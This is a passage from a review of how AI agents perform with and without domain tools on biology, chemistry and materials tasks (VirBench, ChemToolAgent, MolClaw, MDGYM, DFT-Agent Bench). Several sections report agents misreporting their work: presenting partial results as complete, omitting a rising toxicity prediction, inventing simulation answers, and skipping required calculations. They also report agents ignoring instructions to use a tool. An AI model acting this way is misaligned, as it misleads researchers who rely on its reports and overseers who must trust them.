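Nasri and colleagues report that this approach cuts data transfer by more than 98% for large queries. For example, gget virus delivers 3.8 gigabytes for the SARS-CoV-2 sequences released in 2025 that contain the surface glycoprotein, while NCBI's bulk download delivers 284 gigabytes. The saving is much smaller compared with NCBI's other API, which would have delivered 5.3 gigabytes for the same request. The gain in reliability is easier to accept. The researchers ran all 120 queries every hour for a day, and gget virus succeeded every time, while a fixed script using that other API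 succeeded in about 88% of runs.

The scverse manual *gget virus* describes a summary file that the tool writes after each run. The file records the exact command, the software versions and the number of records left after filtering. If a download is interrupted, it also lists the failed requests and gives a command for resuming. In one of the manual's examples, the server delivered 8,500 records before the run failed, but the summary gives the final number of sequences as 0. An agent that read only that line could wrongly report that no such sequences exist.

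Most of the errors that remained in VirBench occurred because the agent mishandled a working tool. The most common mistake was to take a correct result and wrongly filter it again. Some agents processed only part of a large file or passed the wrong arguments, even though the researchers had rewritten the documentation several times to make it clearer. In 25 runs, GPT-5.2-pro ignored the instruction to use the tool and went back to NCBI's own APIs.

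### Ten retrievals in a row

The chance of at least one error grows with the number of retrievals a project needs. GPT-5.5 is 91.3% accurate without the tool, so if errors are independent, its probability of completing ten retrievals without an error is 0.913¹⁰, or about 40%. With the tool, the probability rises to 0.997¹⁰, or about 97%. For Claude Opus 4.7, it rises from 16% to 84%.

Errors aren't independent in practice, because GPT-5.5 tends to fail on the same queries every time. The 40% estimate is therefore much too pessimistic for a project that repeats one easy search ten times, and too optimistic for one that runs ten heavily filtered searches for influenza A. Few projects may need ten retrievals, but the analysis that follows can also introduce errors. Luebbert argues that the required accuracy here is effectively 100%, since one missing record can decide whether a diagnostic test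 appears to cover every circulating strain. That standard is too strict for some purposes, such as a student's rough count of Zika genomes, where being off by two is acceptable.

### How much of the gain is real

VirBench favours gget virus in some respects. It treats the NCBI Virus web page's results as the correct answers, and gget virus is designed to imitate that page, so a score near 100% mainly shows that the imitation is faithful. The agents without the tool had to guess the page's conventions from a prompt that only asked for sequences "from NCBI". The page also isn't always right. For the HIV-1 query, it finds 274 records while gget virus finds 309, because the page's protein filter misses names that are capitalised differently. The larger count is probably more accurate, but VirBench's method would mark it as wrong.

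The same researchers wrote the tool and the benchmark, and knew which filters the APIs lacked. They have kept the full set of queries private to keep it out of training data, which is sensible but makes independent checks harder. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models they tested, paid for computing. That seems a smaller worry, since neither company's models look good in the results without the tool.

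The general models were also limited to 25 turns, and each piece of Python code had to finish within 120 seconds. These limits seriously handicap an agent that has to page through a million records, but they matter much less for an agent whose tool can use a ready-made package. On an ordinary computer, the download could run in the background for an hour. Some of the gap may therefore come from the time limit.

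Other choices favoured the agents. The researchers repeated or excluded runs that ended in an error or gave no readable number, so as not to penalise agents for problems with NCBI's servers. For GPT-5.5 without the tool, 344 of 360 runs remained. Counting excluded runs as failures would put its accuracy at about 87% without the tool and about 97.5% with it. Scoring by count is also lenient, because an agent could find the right number of sequences even if some were the wrong ones.

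Finally, the agents used gget virus because the prompt told them to. The network allowed them to install packages, so they could have found it themselves, but GPT-5.5 did so in only one run, which was also the only run in which it answered that question correctly. The benchmark therefore shows how much the tool helps someone who already knows about it.

None of this seems enough to explain Claude Sonnet 4's 76-point gain, though it could explain a good part of GPT-5.5's 8-point gain.

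### Luebbert's case for rebuilding the databases

Luebbert draws on these results to argue that coding agents have advanced faster than biological ones partly because software already had documented APIs, package managers and tests that show at once whether a change works. Biological databases were designed before agents existed, for people who know how to find their way around them. Luebbert argues that models can be creative with hypotheses, but that the layer that fetches the data should be deterministic, and that those who run databases should start to count agents among their users.

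Nasri puts it more strongly in the Hasso Plattner Institute's *Nasri Ferdous solves a globally known problem in bioinformatics*: "We cannot simply prompt our way out of this data bottleneck." VirBench's own results cast some doubt on this, because accuracy without the tool rose from 17% for the weakest agent to 91% for the strongest, even though the databases were the same for every agent.

Luebbert concedes that the benefit of tools like gget virus may approach zero very soon. The gain from the tool fell from 76 points with Claude Sonnet 4 to 15 with Claude Opus 4.7, and from 32 with GPT-5.2-pro to 8 with GPT-5.5. Stronger models have come out since. We would expect the gain to shrink like this if interfaces were a temporary aid for weak models.

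However, the share of errors that the tool removed has not shrunk. It was between 87% and 97% for every agent, and near the top of that range for GPT-5.5. If a newer model reached 98% accuracy without the tool, and the tool still removed nine errors in ten, accuracy would rise by less than two percentage points, but the chance of getting all of ten retrievals right would rise from 82% to 98%. Whether that justifies a tool depends on how much harm a wrong dataset would do. Luebbert would keep the tools even if agents no longer needed them for accuracy, for cost and auditing reasons much like Wagen's.

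### Other biological databases

VirBench covers one website, and agents do worse on a wider range of sources. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou et al., 2026) includes 86 questions, called DbQA2, that each require a particular record from one or more biological databases. The researchers chose the databases by having a language model analyse where the data in 1,000 recent biology preprints came from or was deposited, then adding suggestions from experts, which gave 43 sources. They picked obscure details so that models couldn't answer from memory.

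That seems to have worked. GPT-5.2 scored 7.0% without tools, and a replication in Inspect Evals' *LABBench2* got 5.8%. Web search and code execution helped, but database questions remained among the hardest in the benchmark. The best score on the leaderboard, Edison Scientific's *LABBench2*, is 45.3%, by a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro. The leaderboard stops at models from early 2026, so current ones may well do better. None of these agents had a dedicated tool for each of the 43 sources, so the low scores don't prove that such tools would fix the problem.

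A badly made tool can also hide a failure. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) examined biological databases that agents reach through ToolUniverse, a collection of several hundred scientific tools. They looked for calls that appear to succeed but return incomplete or misleading results without warning the agent. They manually confirmed 91 such failures across 15 databases, and traced 52 to the databases' own APIs and 25 to ToolUniverse's wrapper code.

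In one case the API for EMDB, an archive of electron microscopy data, capped the number of results, and the agent presented the partial results as complete. In another, a missing filter for ClinicalTrials.gov led the agent to include unsuitable trials. The agents usually mentioned obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't notice failures like these two. Singh and colleagues based their tests on problems they already suspected, so the 91 failures among 198 tests don't show how often ToolUniverse fails in normal use. They also used a small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. A stronger one might notice that a result of exactly 1,000 records looks suspicious, but it couldn't recover a field that the tool had dropped unless it also had a shell.

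gget virus avoids many of these failures because its developers rebuilt the filters that the API lacked. A tool that only passes on what the API offers will pass on the gaps as well.

### Materials databases

The Materials Project is among the best known of several large public databases of calculated material properties. Models can't reproduce these databases from memory. In a project described in the hackathon report *From Knowledge to Action* (2026), a team asked models for lists such as all stable oxides with a band gap above 2 electronvolts (eV). When GPT-5 had to give the database identifiers directly, only 2.5% of its answers were correct, and it missed nearly all the materials that belonged on the lists. In the team's own interface, the model writes a structured query and a program sends it to the Materials Project. *LLaMP* (2024), an early agent built on GPT-4, similarly did best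 with a full set of Materials Project tools.

In *MatQuery*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested how well a model writes such queries when the answer may lie in any of six databases. They used local copies with about 10,000 records each. The databases use different names for the same property. The band gap, for example, is `Egap` in one, `band_gap` in two others and `optb88vdw_bandgap` in a fourth. A DeepSeek model wrote queries that returned the right result for 56.5% of 800 questions, and for 82.4% when the prompt included three worked examples. It chose the right databases about equally often with and without the examples, so most of the gain came from writing better queries. The examples resembled the test questions, which probably inflates the second figure, but a page of examples takes far less work to write than a tool like gget virus.

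A correct query can still return values that aren't comparable. Zhang and Chen grouped records from different databases by chemical formula and found that band gaps differed by more than 0.5 eV in 31.6% of the groups. For silica, SiO₂, four databases gave 0, 4.6, 5.5 and 5.5 eV. Three of these records stored a crystal symmetry, and each symmetry was different, so they probably described different crystals. Restricting the comparison to records with the same symmetry reduced the share of large disagreements only to 23.6%.

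Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026), in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, argue that data are now what a strong agent lacks most. They say it can already run simulations but can't access the results that a research group has built up over years. They connected Claude Code, a commercial coding agent running Claude Opus 5.5, to their database Alexandria, which holds about 15 million calculations on crystals. They also gave it models that predict properties and a graph of the reactions between stable compounds. Then they asked it for a material that nobody had tried in a solar cell and that a laboratory could make from cheap, non-toxic elements.

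With all the tools, the agent read the descriptions of the data, wrote its own database query and arrived at Sr₂ZnP₂ in under five minutes. The standard calculation gives this compound a band gap of 0.80 eV, below the 1 to 2 eV range the agent was searching. The agent preferred a more accurate method, but the database had no value from that method for Sr₂ZnP₂, so the agent used a model to predict one and got 1.63 eV. The researchers later did the full calculation and got 1.50 eV. The agent also used the reaction graph to choose a crucible that wouldn't react with the product.

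Without the reaction graph and accompanying written procedures, the agent found another plausible compound but could calculate little about how to make it. With web search alone, the agent proposed Ba₃Zr₂S₇ in a minute, but researchers had already grown and described that compound in 2019.

These were single runs, and the researchers were testing their own database with credits from Anthropic. The agent with web search could search and read pages but had no shell, so it couldn't run code. Because Alexandria is open to the public, an agent that could run code might have downloaded the data and written the same query. It would still have lacked the reaction graph, which took more than 15,000 processor-core hours to compute. The experiment is good evidence that the data matter, but it doesn't show how much the interface adds.

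The Materials Project now supplies its own interface, an MCP server included in its software for programmers. According to *MP + LLMs (MCP)*, the server has two main tools. `search` returns many materials with a few details each, and `fetch` returns more details about one. If an agent gives `fetch` a formula instead of an identifier, it gets only the most stable material with that formula, which for silica is one crystal form out of many. The documentation explains this, but an agent that overlooks the explanation could easily report the band gap of the wrong crystal.

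## Chemistry questions with and without specialised tools

Databases only cover recorded compounds, so a chemist who has just designed a molecule needs other ways to name it, predict its properties and work out how to make it. Specialist programs did these jobs before general models could, and since 2023 researchers have been testing how much those programs help when a general model calls them.

### ChemCrow's fourteen tasks

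ChemCrow, one of the first chemistry agents built on a language model, connects GPT-4 to 18 expert-designed tools, ranging from web search to reaction prediction. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) argued that excellent chemistry programs already existed but were hard to learn, and that a single accessible platform could help. They report that the agent planned and carried out the syntheses of an insect repellent and three organocatalysts (small organic molecules that speed up reactions). It also guided the discovery of a new chromophore, a molecule that gives a substance its colour.

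A finished compound is good evidence that one plan worked, but a handful of syntheses can't show how often an agent gets chemistry right. The insect repellent was DEET, which has been on sale for decades, so GPT-4 had probably seen recipes for it. Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *ChemToolAgent*, objected that the evaluation covered only 14 tasks, mostly about making compounds. One answer therefore moves the score by seven percentage points, and the emphasis on synthesis favours an agent with synthesis tools.

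Human experts and a language model graded ChemCrow's answers. Language models can grade chemistry answers poorly. In *TeLLAgent* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two model graders missed severe factual errors in GPT-5's answers to three of twelve questions about solar-cell materials.

### Molecules as text

Larger tests need answers that a program can mark, and in chemistry this usually means molecules written as text. In SMILES, the notation used earlier for ibuprofen, letters stand for atoms, parentheses enclose branches, and matching digits show where a ring closes. One molecule can have many correct strings. Ethanol, for example, can be `CCO` or `OCC`, depending on which end the writer starts from. Grading programs therefore convert every answer to a canonical form, a single standard string for each molecule. Different chemistry packages may produce different standard strings, so a fair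 comparison has to use the same package throughout.

Chemists also use IUPAC names, which follow international naming rules. Ibuprofen's is 2-[4-(2-methylpropyl)phenyl]propanoic acid. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026) points out that a language model can read such a name as natural language because its parts have meaning, whereas SMILES is symbolic code. To turn a name into a structure, the model assembles the parts in the stated positions. The reverse is usually harder, since the model must apply the naming rules to choose the main chain or ring, number its atoms and order the attached groups. A wrong number can produce the name of a different compound.

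Other notations are designed to prevent particular mistakes. Li and colleagues explain that every string in SELFIES, an alternative to SMILES, corresponds to a chemically valid molecule, though not necessarily one that is stable or possible to make. *MoleCode unlocks structural intelligence in large language models* (2026) describes a format that explicitly lists a molecule's atoms and bonds.

### ChemToolAgent's mixed results

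Yu and colleagues expanded ChemCrow into ChemToolAgent, which has 29 tools. They wrote 16 new tools and improved six old ones. Some of ChemCrow's tools had stopped working properly within two years of its release. Its reaction predictor, for example, failed with an error about a missing project identifier.

The team ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the tools. The specialised test had 700 questions, 50 for each of 14 kinds of task. They also used three sets of exam questions: 70 at high-school and college level, 223 college calculations and 93 graduate-level questions. The table shows all three exam sets and four of the 14 specialised tasks.

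| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure to IUPAC name | 0% | 70% | 2% | 70% |
| IUPAC name to structure | 0% | 64% | 10% | 68% |
| Predicting a reaction's product | 12% | 78% | 22% | 80% |
| Planning a synthesis step | 0% | 42% | 0% | 42% |
| High-school and college questions | 80.5% | 71.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
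| College calculations | 60.7% | 60.1% | 60.7% | 65.9% |
| Graduate-level questions | 40.5% | 33.8% | 52.3% | 45.9% |

On the specialised tasks, nearly all of the performance came from the tools. Specialist programs with no general model scored 78% on reaction prediction and 42% on synthesis planning, the same as GPT-4o with tools. The general model mostly passed each question to the right program and copied out the result, which also explains why GPT-4o and Claude did about equally well.

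The result was different for naming, where the best specialist program scored 54% and ChemToolAgent scored 70%. ChemToolAgent's naming tool searches PubChem and another database before it uses a neural network, so much of the difference probably comes from looking up known compounds, which wouldn't help with a new one. The synthesis score is probably too low. The task is to identify the starting materials for a given product, and only the recorded answer counts, although chemists can often make a compound in several ways.

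The exam results surprised Yu and colleagues. Tools lowered the score in five of the six comparisons. This pattern is stronger evidence than any single drop, since GPT-4o's drop on the graduate-level set, for example, was about six questions out of 93 and could be chance. The exception was Claude on college calculations, which Yu and colleagues credit to its frequent use of Python. Python isn't a chemistry tool, so this is a point in favour of giving models a general-purpose computer.

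### Why the exam scores fell

A chemist and two doctoral students reviewed the GPT-4o agent's mistakes. They traced over 99% of 102 errors on the specialised tasks to the tools, mainly to neural networks that made wrong predictions. Over 90% of 64 errors on the high-school and college questions were reasoning errors, typically a slip partway through a sensible method.

In one exam question, the agent had to work out what remains after 1.0 gram of rubidium reacts with 1.0 gram of bromine. It used Python to convert the masses into 0.0117 moles of rubidium and 0.0063 moles of bromine. It then worked out that this much rubidium needs only 0.00585 moles of bromine, which means that some bromine is left over. The tool worked correctly, but the agent still concluded that the bromine would run out first.

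The percentages make tool errors and reasoning errors look more separate than they are. In one case, a toxicity predictor correctly gave a compound a low probability of being toxic (7.85%). The agent then searched PubChem, got the opposite answer and accepted it. Yu and colleagues count this as a tool error because the tools disagreed, but a better model might have weighed the two answers differently.

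They suggest two reasons why tools might worsen reasoning. One is that the model is overloaded, because it has to understand the question, choose tools and interpret their output in a longer and more complicated conversation. The other is that tool outputs can be wrong or conflict with what the model already knows. For instance, the agent searched the web for the element with the lowest electron affinity among fluorine, silicon, oxygen and calcium. The search tool returned silicon, and the agent accepted it, although the correct answer is calcium.

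Yu and colleagues offer both explanations as hypotheses and didn't test either directly. The closest they came was a run with five worked examples in the prompt. This raised Claude with tools from 70.0% to 82.9% on the high-school and college questions, above the 78.6% that Claude scored with examples but no tools. GPT-4o with tools also improved, from 71.0% to 75.7%, but stayed below GPT-4o alone. The examples may have reduced the overload or taught the agent when not to use the tools. The experiment also didn't include an agent with the same step-by-step loop but no tools, so the loop itself could have caused some of the drop in scores.

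Later work hasn't settled the matter. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ChemHTS*, asked GPT-4o to write structures for 100 described molecules. Alone, it got 1% exactly right. It got 35% with a chemistry-trained language model as a tool, and 34% when it also had a name lookup. Searching for the best order in which to call the tools raised the score to 38%. Adding the second tool lowered the score by only one point, but two tools are far fewer than 29. Sun and colleagues tried to avoid overload by giving planning to one model and tool use to another. Experts rated this system above GPT-5 for factual accuracy, 8.86 to 8.08, but it had 30 specialised tools and GPT-5 worked alone. Comparing the system with a single agent that had the same model and tools would better test whether dividing the work helps.

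The penalty from using tools on exam questions may matter less now. According to *SupraBench* (2026), the 2025 ChemBench evaluation of over 2,700 questions showed that leading models can match or beat expert chemists on textbook-style questions. A chemistry tool adds little when the model can already answer correctly, but the result doesn't show whether access to 29 tools would still make a current model's answers worse.

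### Names and structures since 2024

General models have become much better at reading molecular structure without tools. *MolLangBench* includes a task that asks a model to write a molecule's structure from a description that experts checked for ambiguity. *MolLangData* (2026) reports results for current models on two sets of 200 such descriptions. Claude Fable 5 got about 92% right on one set and 86.5% on the other, although its results are partial. Gemini 3.7 Flash got 75% and 82.5%, and the weaker open model Gemma 4 31B got 17% and 30.5%.

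GPT-4o's 1% in the ChemHTS experiment isn't a fair baseline here, because the descriptions in that experiment came from a different collection and often specified the molecule less directly. Still, a model that correctly writes nine in ten structures from prose is clearly more capable than GPT-4o was when it failed all 50 name conversions. The strongest models have probably closed most of the 2024 gap in turning words into structures.

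But an error rate of 8% to 14% is high for converting names into structures, because every later calculation depends on that step. OPSIN, a free program that an agent can install on a general computer, converts systematic names into structures by rule. It is worth using to check a model's conversions, even if they are usually correct.

There is less evidence on the reverse task, naming a structure. Edison Scientific's *Molecules* reports that the company's agent with chemistry tools scored 60.2% on a specialised chemistry benchmark, against 43.7% for ether0, a model the company had trained for those tasks. Naming was among the tasks that improved most. Edison was testing its own product and compared it with a specialised model, not the strongest general models. The result gives some reason to think that tools still helped with naming, but it does not show how much they would help Claude Fable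 5.

### Calculated properties

Many molecular properties can be calculated from a molecule's structure using a fixed procedure. In 2024, GPT-4o gave the correct molecular formula for only 8% of SMILES strings without tools, and for all of them with tools. *MolClaw* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder version of this ability in all three settings. Its benchmark, MolBench, includes 50 questions on identifying molecules that meet certain numerical limits.

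Eight models working alone averaged 26% on the chemistry questions, and the best scored 48%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32% alone, but 96% and 98% in two general coding agents, where it wrote short scripts with the chemistry package RDKit. Adding MolClaw, a set of 70 skills and more than 30 specialist programs, changed neither score, so running code was enough to make up for the model's poor calculation on these questions.

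Models do worse on harder programming tasks. *MolViBench* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) contains 358 tasks in which a model must write a Python function, mainly with RDKit. The easiest require a single operation, such as calculating a molecular weight. The hardest require a pipeline that, for example, generates a library of compounds, filters it, then scores and ranks the remaining compounds. The best of nine models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, passed 39.7% of the tasks when it could repair code that had failed to run. It passed 79% at the easiest level and 8% at the hardest, where no model reached 10%.

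These figures understate what the models can do. The prompt didn't specify the exact form of the output, yet most of the harder tasks required a list or a set of labelled values. A program could calculate everything correctly and still fail because it named a column "weight" instead of "mol_weight". When the researchers also accepted programs that ran and used at least 70% of the same kinds of RDKit function as the reference solution, the best score rose to 72.6%. That standard is too generous, because a program can use the right functions in the wrong way. The true success rate probably lies between the two scores.

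When Claude used error messages to repair its programs, the share that ran rose from 94.1% to 98.9%, but its pass rate rose only from 38.8% to 39.7%. Nearly all the remaining failures were therefore programs that ran but gave an answer that failed the test.

MolViBench also has some bearing on the overload explanation. In one condition, a second copy of the model tested the first copy's code and sent back criticism. This raised DeepSeek-V3.2 Reasoner's score from 29.9% to 34.1% but lowered Claude's from 38.8% to 34.1%. Dividing the work between agents therefore does not always help, and the researchers suspect that it leads strong models to make unnecessary changes to good code.

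### Predicting NMR spectra

General models predict NMR spectra well without specialised tools, although the task seems suited to dedicated software. The peaks in an NMR spectrum come from chemically distinct hydrogens or carbons, and chemists give their positions in parts per million (ppm). Wagen cites a comparison with commercial software from *How Claude performs on NMR prediction and structure elucidation* (Kamber, 2026). Kamber, a chemist at Anthropic, took 20 new compounds from preprints that appeared after the models' training ended, and fixed the selection before running any predictions. Each tool received the compound's SMILES string and the solvent.

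Claude Opus 4.7 placed the hydrogen peaks with an average error of 0.079 ppm, the lowest of any tool. For carbon, its average error was 1.37 ppm, compared with 1.48 ppm for the commercial package MestReNova. The three Claude models got 80% to 84% of the spacings within split peaks right to within half a hertz, compared with 26% to 35% for the two commercial packages, MestReNova and ChemDraw.

Kamber also gave Claude 15 problems in the opposite direction, which involved working out a structure from its molecular formula and spectra. Claude solved the eight simpler ones on all three attempts. For the seven harder ones, it also received the structure of the starting material and succeeded in 18 of 21 attempts. ChemDraw can't do this task, and MestReNova only helps match peaks to a structure the chemist already has.

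The study is small, and Anthropic was testing its own model. The 20 compounds came from four chemical families, and MestReNova's hydrogen score covers only 267 of 401 hydrogens, so it isn't directly comparable with Claude's. An average carbon error above 1 ppm is also outside the range that Kamber counts as correct. I still think the result is good evidence that a chemist with a routine spectrum no longer needs a domain tool to get an answer of commercial quality. Two-dimensional spectra and handedness, which matter for complicated natural products, remain untested.

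### Reactions and drug binding

The evidence that the gap has closed is weakest for reactions. GPT-4o gained 66 points from a reaction predictor and 42 from a synthesis planner, and current models' results in NMR prediction and their better reading of SMILES don't show that they could now do without these tools. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Making Claude a chemist* described synthesis planning as "still being scoped", while spectral analysis was far enough along to benchmark. Anthropic also points to a shortage of data, which affects specialist programs too, since chemists seldom publish failed reactions and many papers sit behind paywalls. Even with tools, agents can make mistakes in practical planning. *Agentic Systems for Molecular Sciences* reports that they are only about 50% accurate when estimating the cost of chemicals.

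Predicting drug binding, which ChemToolAgent didn't test, is now one of the tasks where domain tools help most clearly. In MolBench, an agent predicts which molecule in each of 37 pairs binds more strongly to a protein. Guessing would give about 50%. The eight models alone averaged 43.6%, and the best scored 56.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 51.4% in both general coding agents. With MolClaw, it scored 81.1% in one and 73.0% in the other.

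At its best, MolClaw got 30 pairs right, while the same coding agent without it got 19. The sample is small, and the same team built the benchmark and the agent, but an improvement this large is unlikely to be luck. Its cause is less certain. Zhang and colleagues credit their written workflows, which guide the agent through preparing the protein, running the prediction and scoring the result. But MolClaw also includes Boltz-2, a specialist model trained to predict binding strength. If the gain comes mainly from Boltz-2, a coding agent that installed it might do nearly as well without the 70 skills.

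Specialist predictions also help only if the agent reads all of them. In one of MolClaw's longer trials, the agent improved a molecule's drug-likeness score from 0.377 to 0.799 over several rounds, and the predicted risk to the heart fell sharply. Over the same rounds, the predicted probability that the molecule causes mutations rose from 0.165 to 0.462. The tool had calculated both probabilities, but the agent never mentioned the increase in its reports.

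## Setting up and running simulations

A simulator requires far more input from its user than a toxicity predictor, which takes a molecule and returns a number. The earlier example of a drug bound to a protein showed how much the user has to specify. A simulator will also usually run even if its instructions make no physical sense.

### What a simulator needs from its user

Chromium oxide, Cr₂O₃, is a common green pigment. Suppose a researcher wants to calculate its band gap with density functional theory (DFT), using a free program called Quantum ESPRESSO.

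The researcher first supplies an input structure. The smallest repeating unit of Cr₂O₃ contains four chromium and six oxygen atoms, and the program treats the crystal as endless copies of that unit.

The researcher then chooses a physical model. DFT needs a functional, a formula that approximates how the electrons affect one another. It also needs a pseudopotential for each element, which stands in for the inner electrons so that the program only has to model the outer ones. Chromium atoms behave like small magnets, so the researcher must set the program to treat the two electron spin directions separately, and give each chromium atom a starting magnetic moment.

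The numerical settings control how finely the program calculates. It builds the electrons' wavefunctions from simpler waves up to a cutoff energy and samples them on a grid of k-points. A higher cutoff and a denser grid give a more accurate answer but take longer.

The program starts from a guess at where the electrons are, calculates the potential that this arrangement creates, solves for the electrons again in that potential, and repeats until the result stops changing. It then reports that the calculation has converged, but only for the chosen cutoff and grid. The researcher still has to raise the cutoff and refine the grid over several runs until the band gap stops changing.

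Finally, someone has to interpret the output, which includes the density of states, or the number of electron states at each energy. The material has a band gap if there is a range without any states just above the highest filled level. Otherwise, the calculation describes a metal.

### An insulator that came out as a metal

*DFT-Agent Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on more than 200 Quantum ESPRESSO tasks, with Cr₂O₃ among the materials. Cr₂O₃ is an insulator whose chromium magnetic moments alternate in direction and cancel out. A converged run with the standard functional reproduces this alternating state and gives a band gap of 1.2 eV, but one agent submitted a run in which Cr₂O₃ was a metal.

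This can happen without a crash. The loop finds a solution near its starting point, and that solution may not have the lowest energy. For example, if all the chromium moments start at zero or point the same way, the loop can settle into the wrong magnetic state, and the program still prints its usual completion message. A materials scientist would probably be suspicious, because the pigment doesn't conduct electricity like a metal. Comparing the calculated gap with experiment is of limited help, because the measured gap is about 3.4 eV and even the correct calculation is far from that. The user has to know which errors are normal for the method.

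Other silent errors are easier to catch. To find how stiff a crystal is, an agent applies small strains ε, reads off the stresses σ and fits the constants C in σ = Cε. DeepSeek V4 Pro, working with little more than a shell, wrote fitting code that got the magnitudes right but the signs wrong. This is an easy mistake to make because programs differ in whether they count compression as positive. But a crystal with these constants would push itself further apart when stretched, so one line of code checking for a positive stiffness would have exposed the error.

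The reference answer can also be wrong. For cobalt oxide, the benchmark's calculation produced a distorted crystal, but a common correction for metals like cobalt removes the distortion. The agent scored zero because it refused to submit the distorted structure, even though its refusal was physically sound.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether each agent had done the required calculations. An agent might need seven points to fit a curve of energy against volume, finish only three, and still get a result within the tolerance. The check rejected 26 runs, about 1.6% of the total, and 20 of those had scored at least 0.85 out of 1 for their numerical results. Some of the rejected runs had only named the wrong log file, so not every rejection means that calculations were missing.

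### Domain knowledge in the weights or in documents

A model could learn to use materials software through extra training on materials science, or it could read the documentation when needed. *MatTools* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on both approaches from tests built around pymatgen, a widely used Python library for analysing materials and preparing simulations.

The first test has 69,225 multiple-choice questions about the library's code and documentation. Nine general models scored between 74% and 83%. Of three models with special training in materials and chemistry, the best scored 32% and the other two below 0.2%.

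The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and ignorance alone can't explain a score near zero. The two weakest models mostly failed because they didn't put their answers in the required format. In another example, the specialised model Darwin was asked to define a grain boundary and replied "2.39883", while the general model it was built from gave the textbook definition. The extra training seems to have damaged the ability to follow instructions. Size doesn't explain the gap, since all three specialised models have seven or eight billion parameters and a general model with seven billion scored about 75%.

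The second test required models to write working Python code to calculate 138 properties of crystal defects across 49 questions. GPT-4o's code ran for 45.6% of the questions and got 18.4% of the properties right. No model working alone got more than about 26% right.

Liu and colleagues then let GPT-4o search a set of documents and added the relevant passages to its prompt. The documents that helped most were written by another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, from the library's code. With these, 67.4% of GPT-4o's programs ran and it got 39.6% of the properties right, relative increases of 47.8% and 115.7%. The library's official documentation raised correct answers only to about 24%.

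The model-written documents explain each function's purpose and include more examples, which may be why they worked better than the official documentation. Some of the advantage may also come from how the researchers split the text. They split the model-written documents by function and class, but the official documentation after a set number of characters.

These results favour combining a general model with domain documentation. The general model keeps its ability to write code and follow instructions, and a developer can update the documents when the software changes without retraining the model. The results don't rule out specialised training, because the three specialised models were small and none had trained on materials code.

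HoneyComb, the early materials agent, also added domain knowledge from outside the model, using a curated knowledge base and a collection of verified functions. According to Liu and colleagues, it improved models' scores on MaScQA, a set of materials science questions, partly by turning questions into code-completion tasks. This is good evidence that the added knowledge and calculators help models answer questions, but the test didn't require them to set up a simulation.

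Some errors remain even when a model has documentation. When GPT-4o could read the model-written documentation and revise its code after each run, it got about 55% of the properties right. Failures from missing imports fell from 16 to 5, but failures from faulty logic rose from 5 to 12, probably because programs that used to crash now finished and gave a wrong answer.

### Molecular simulations on a general computer

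Writing a pymatgen script is much easier than running a whole simulation. *MDGYM* (Kumar, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 169 molecular dynamics simulations, from which the agents had to calculate 303 quantities. The simulations use two programs, or engines: GROMACS, which is popular for proteins and other biological molecules, and LAMMPS, which is more common for metals, polymers and other materials.

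Easy tasks require a quantity the engine reports almost directly, such as average temperature. Medium tasks need more processing, such as counting hydrogen bonds. Hard tasks need a special procedure, such as stretching a material to find its stiffness, or fitting a line to how far atoms have moved over time to find how fast they diffuse. The agents had a shell with both engines installed and the necessary starting files, but no domain interface. A task counted as solved only if every requested number was within 5% of the reference.

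| Agent and model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 21% | 7% | 4% |
| Codex (GPT-5.2-Codex) | 21% | 4% | 4% |
| OpenHands (Qwen3-Coder) | 2% | near 0% | near 0% |
| OpenHands (gpt-oss-20B) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Kumar and colleagues attribute the low scores to a lack of physical understanding, and stress that a wrong force field or time step usually produces no error message. That is true of simulation in general, but most of the failures here were visible. On easy tasks, Claude Code tried to run a simulation in 84% of cases and produced an answer in only 33%, while the figures for Codex were 98% and 37%. About three quarters of the LAMMPS errors in the two agents' failed runs were syntax errors. With GROMACS, the most common problem was a mismatch between the atomic coordinate file and the topology file.

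Silent errors matter more on the hard tasks. Claude Code produced an answer for 25% of these and fully solved 4%, so about five in six of its answers were at least partly wrong. Even when the simulation is sound, a mistake in the analysis can make the answer wrong. For example, researchers find the glass transition temperature, at which a liquid polymer stiffens into a glass, by fitting two straight lines to a plot of density against temperature and taking the temperature where they cross. An agent that fits the lines over the wrong ranges will get the wrong result.

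The weaker models failed differently. Made-up answers accounted for 46% of the errors in Qwen3-Coder's failed runs, and it answered many of the easy tasks without running a simulation. gpt-oss-20B mostly gave up early.

The time limit probably lowered all the scores. Each agent had 300 seconds plus three times the running time of the reference simulation. If the reference took one minute, the agent had eight minutes to read the task, write the input files, run the simulation, fix its mistakes and analyse the result. Many syntax errors are easy to fix with more time. Five human experts who ran some of the same simulations got 87 of 95 quantities right, which suggests the reference values are mostly sound. The researchers used this result to validate the answers and don't present it as a human baseline.

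The tests took place in April and May 2026, and stronger models have come out since. The tests also had no condition with a domain interface, so they can't show whether one would have helped.

### Electronic structure with and without a domain interface

DFT-Agent Bench compares a general agent with a specialised one. The general agent had four tools, for writing files, running shell commands, reading output and submitting a result. The specialised agent had tools made for Quantum ESPRESSO, along with a check on input files, written domain knowledge, a helper agent for calculations that wouldn't converge, and a verifier. Each agent ran on both DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

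On a fixed set of 100 tasks, the domain interface raised DeepSeek's average score from 0.71 to 0.88. Claude also scored 0.88 with the interface, 0.10 above its best earlier attempts without it. The gain depended heavily on the task. Both models already scored near the maximum on simple relaxations, in which the program adjusts a crystal until the forces on its atoms vanish. For magnetic materials such as Cr₂O₃, the interface raised both models' relaxation scores by 0.17.

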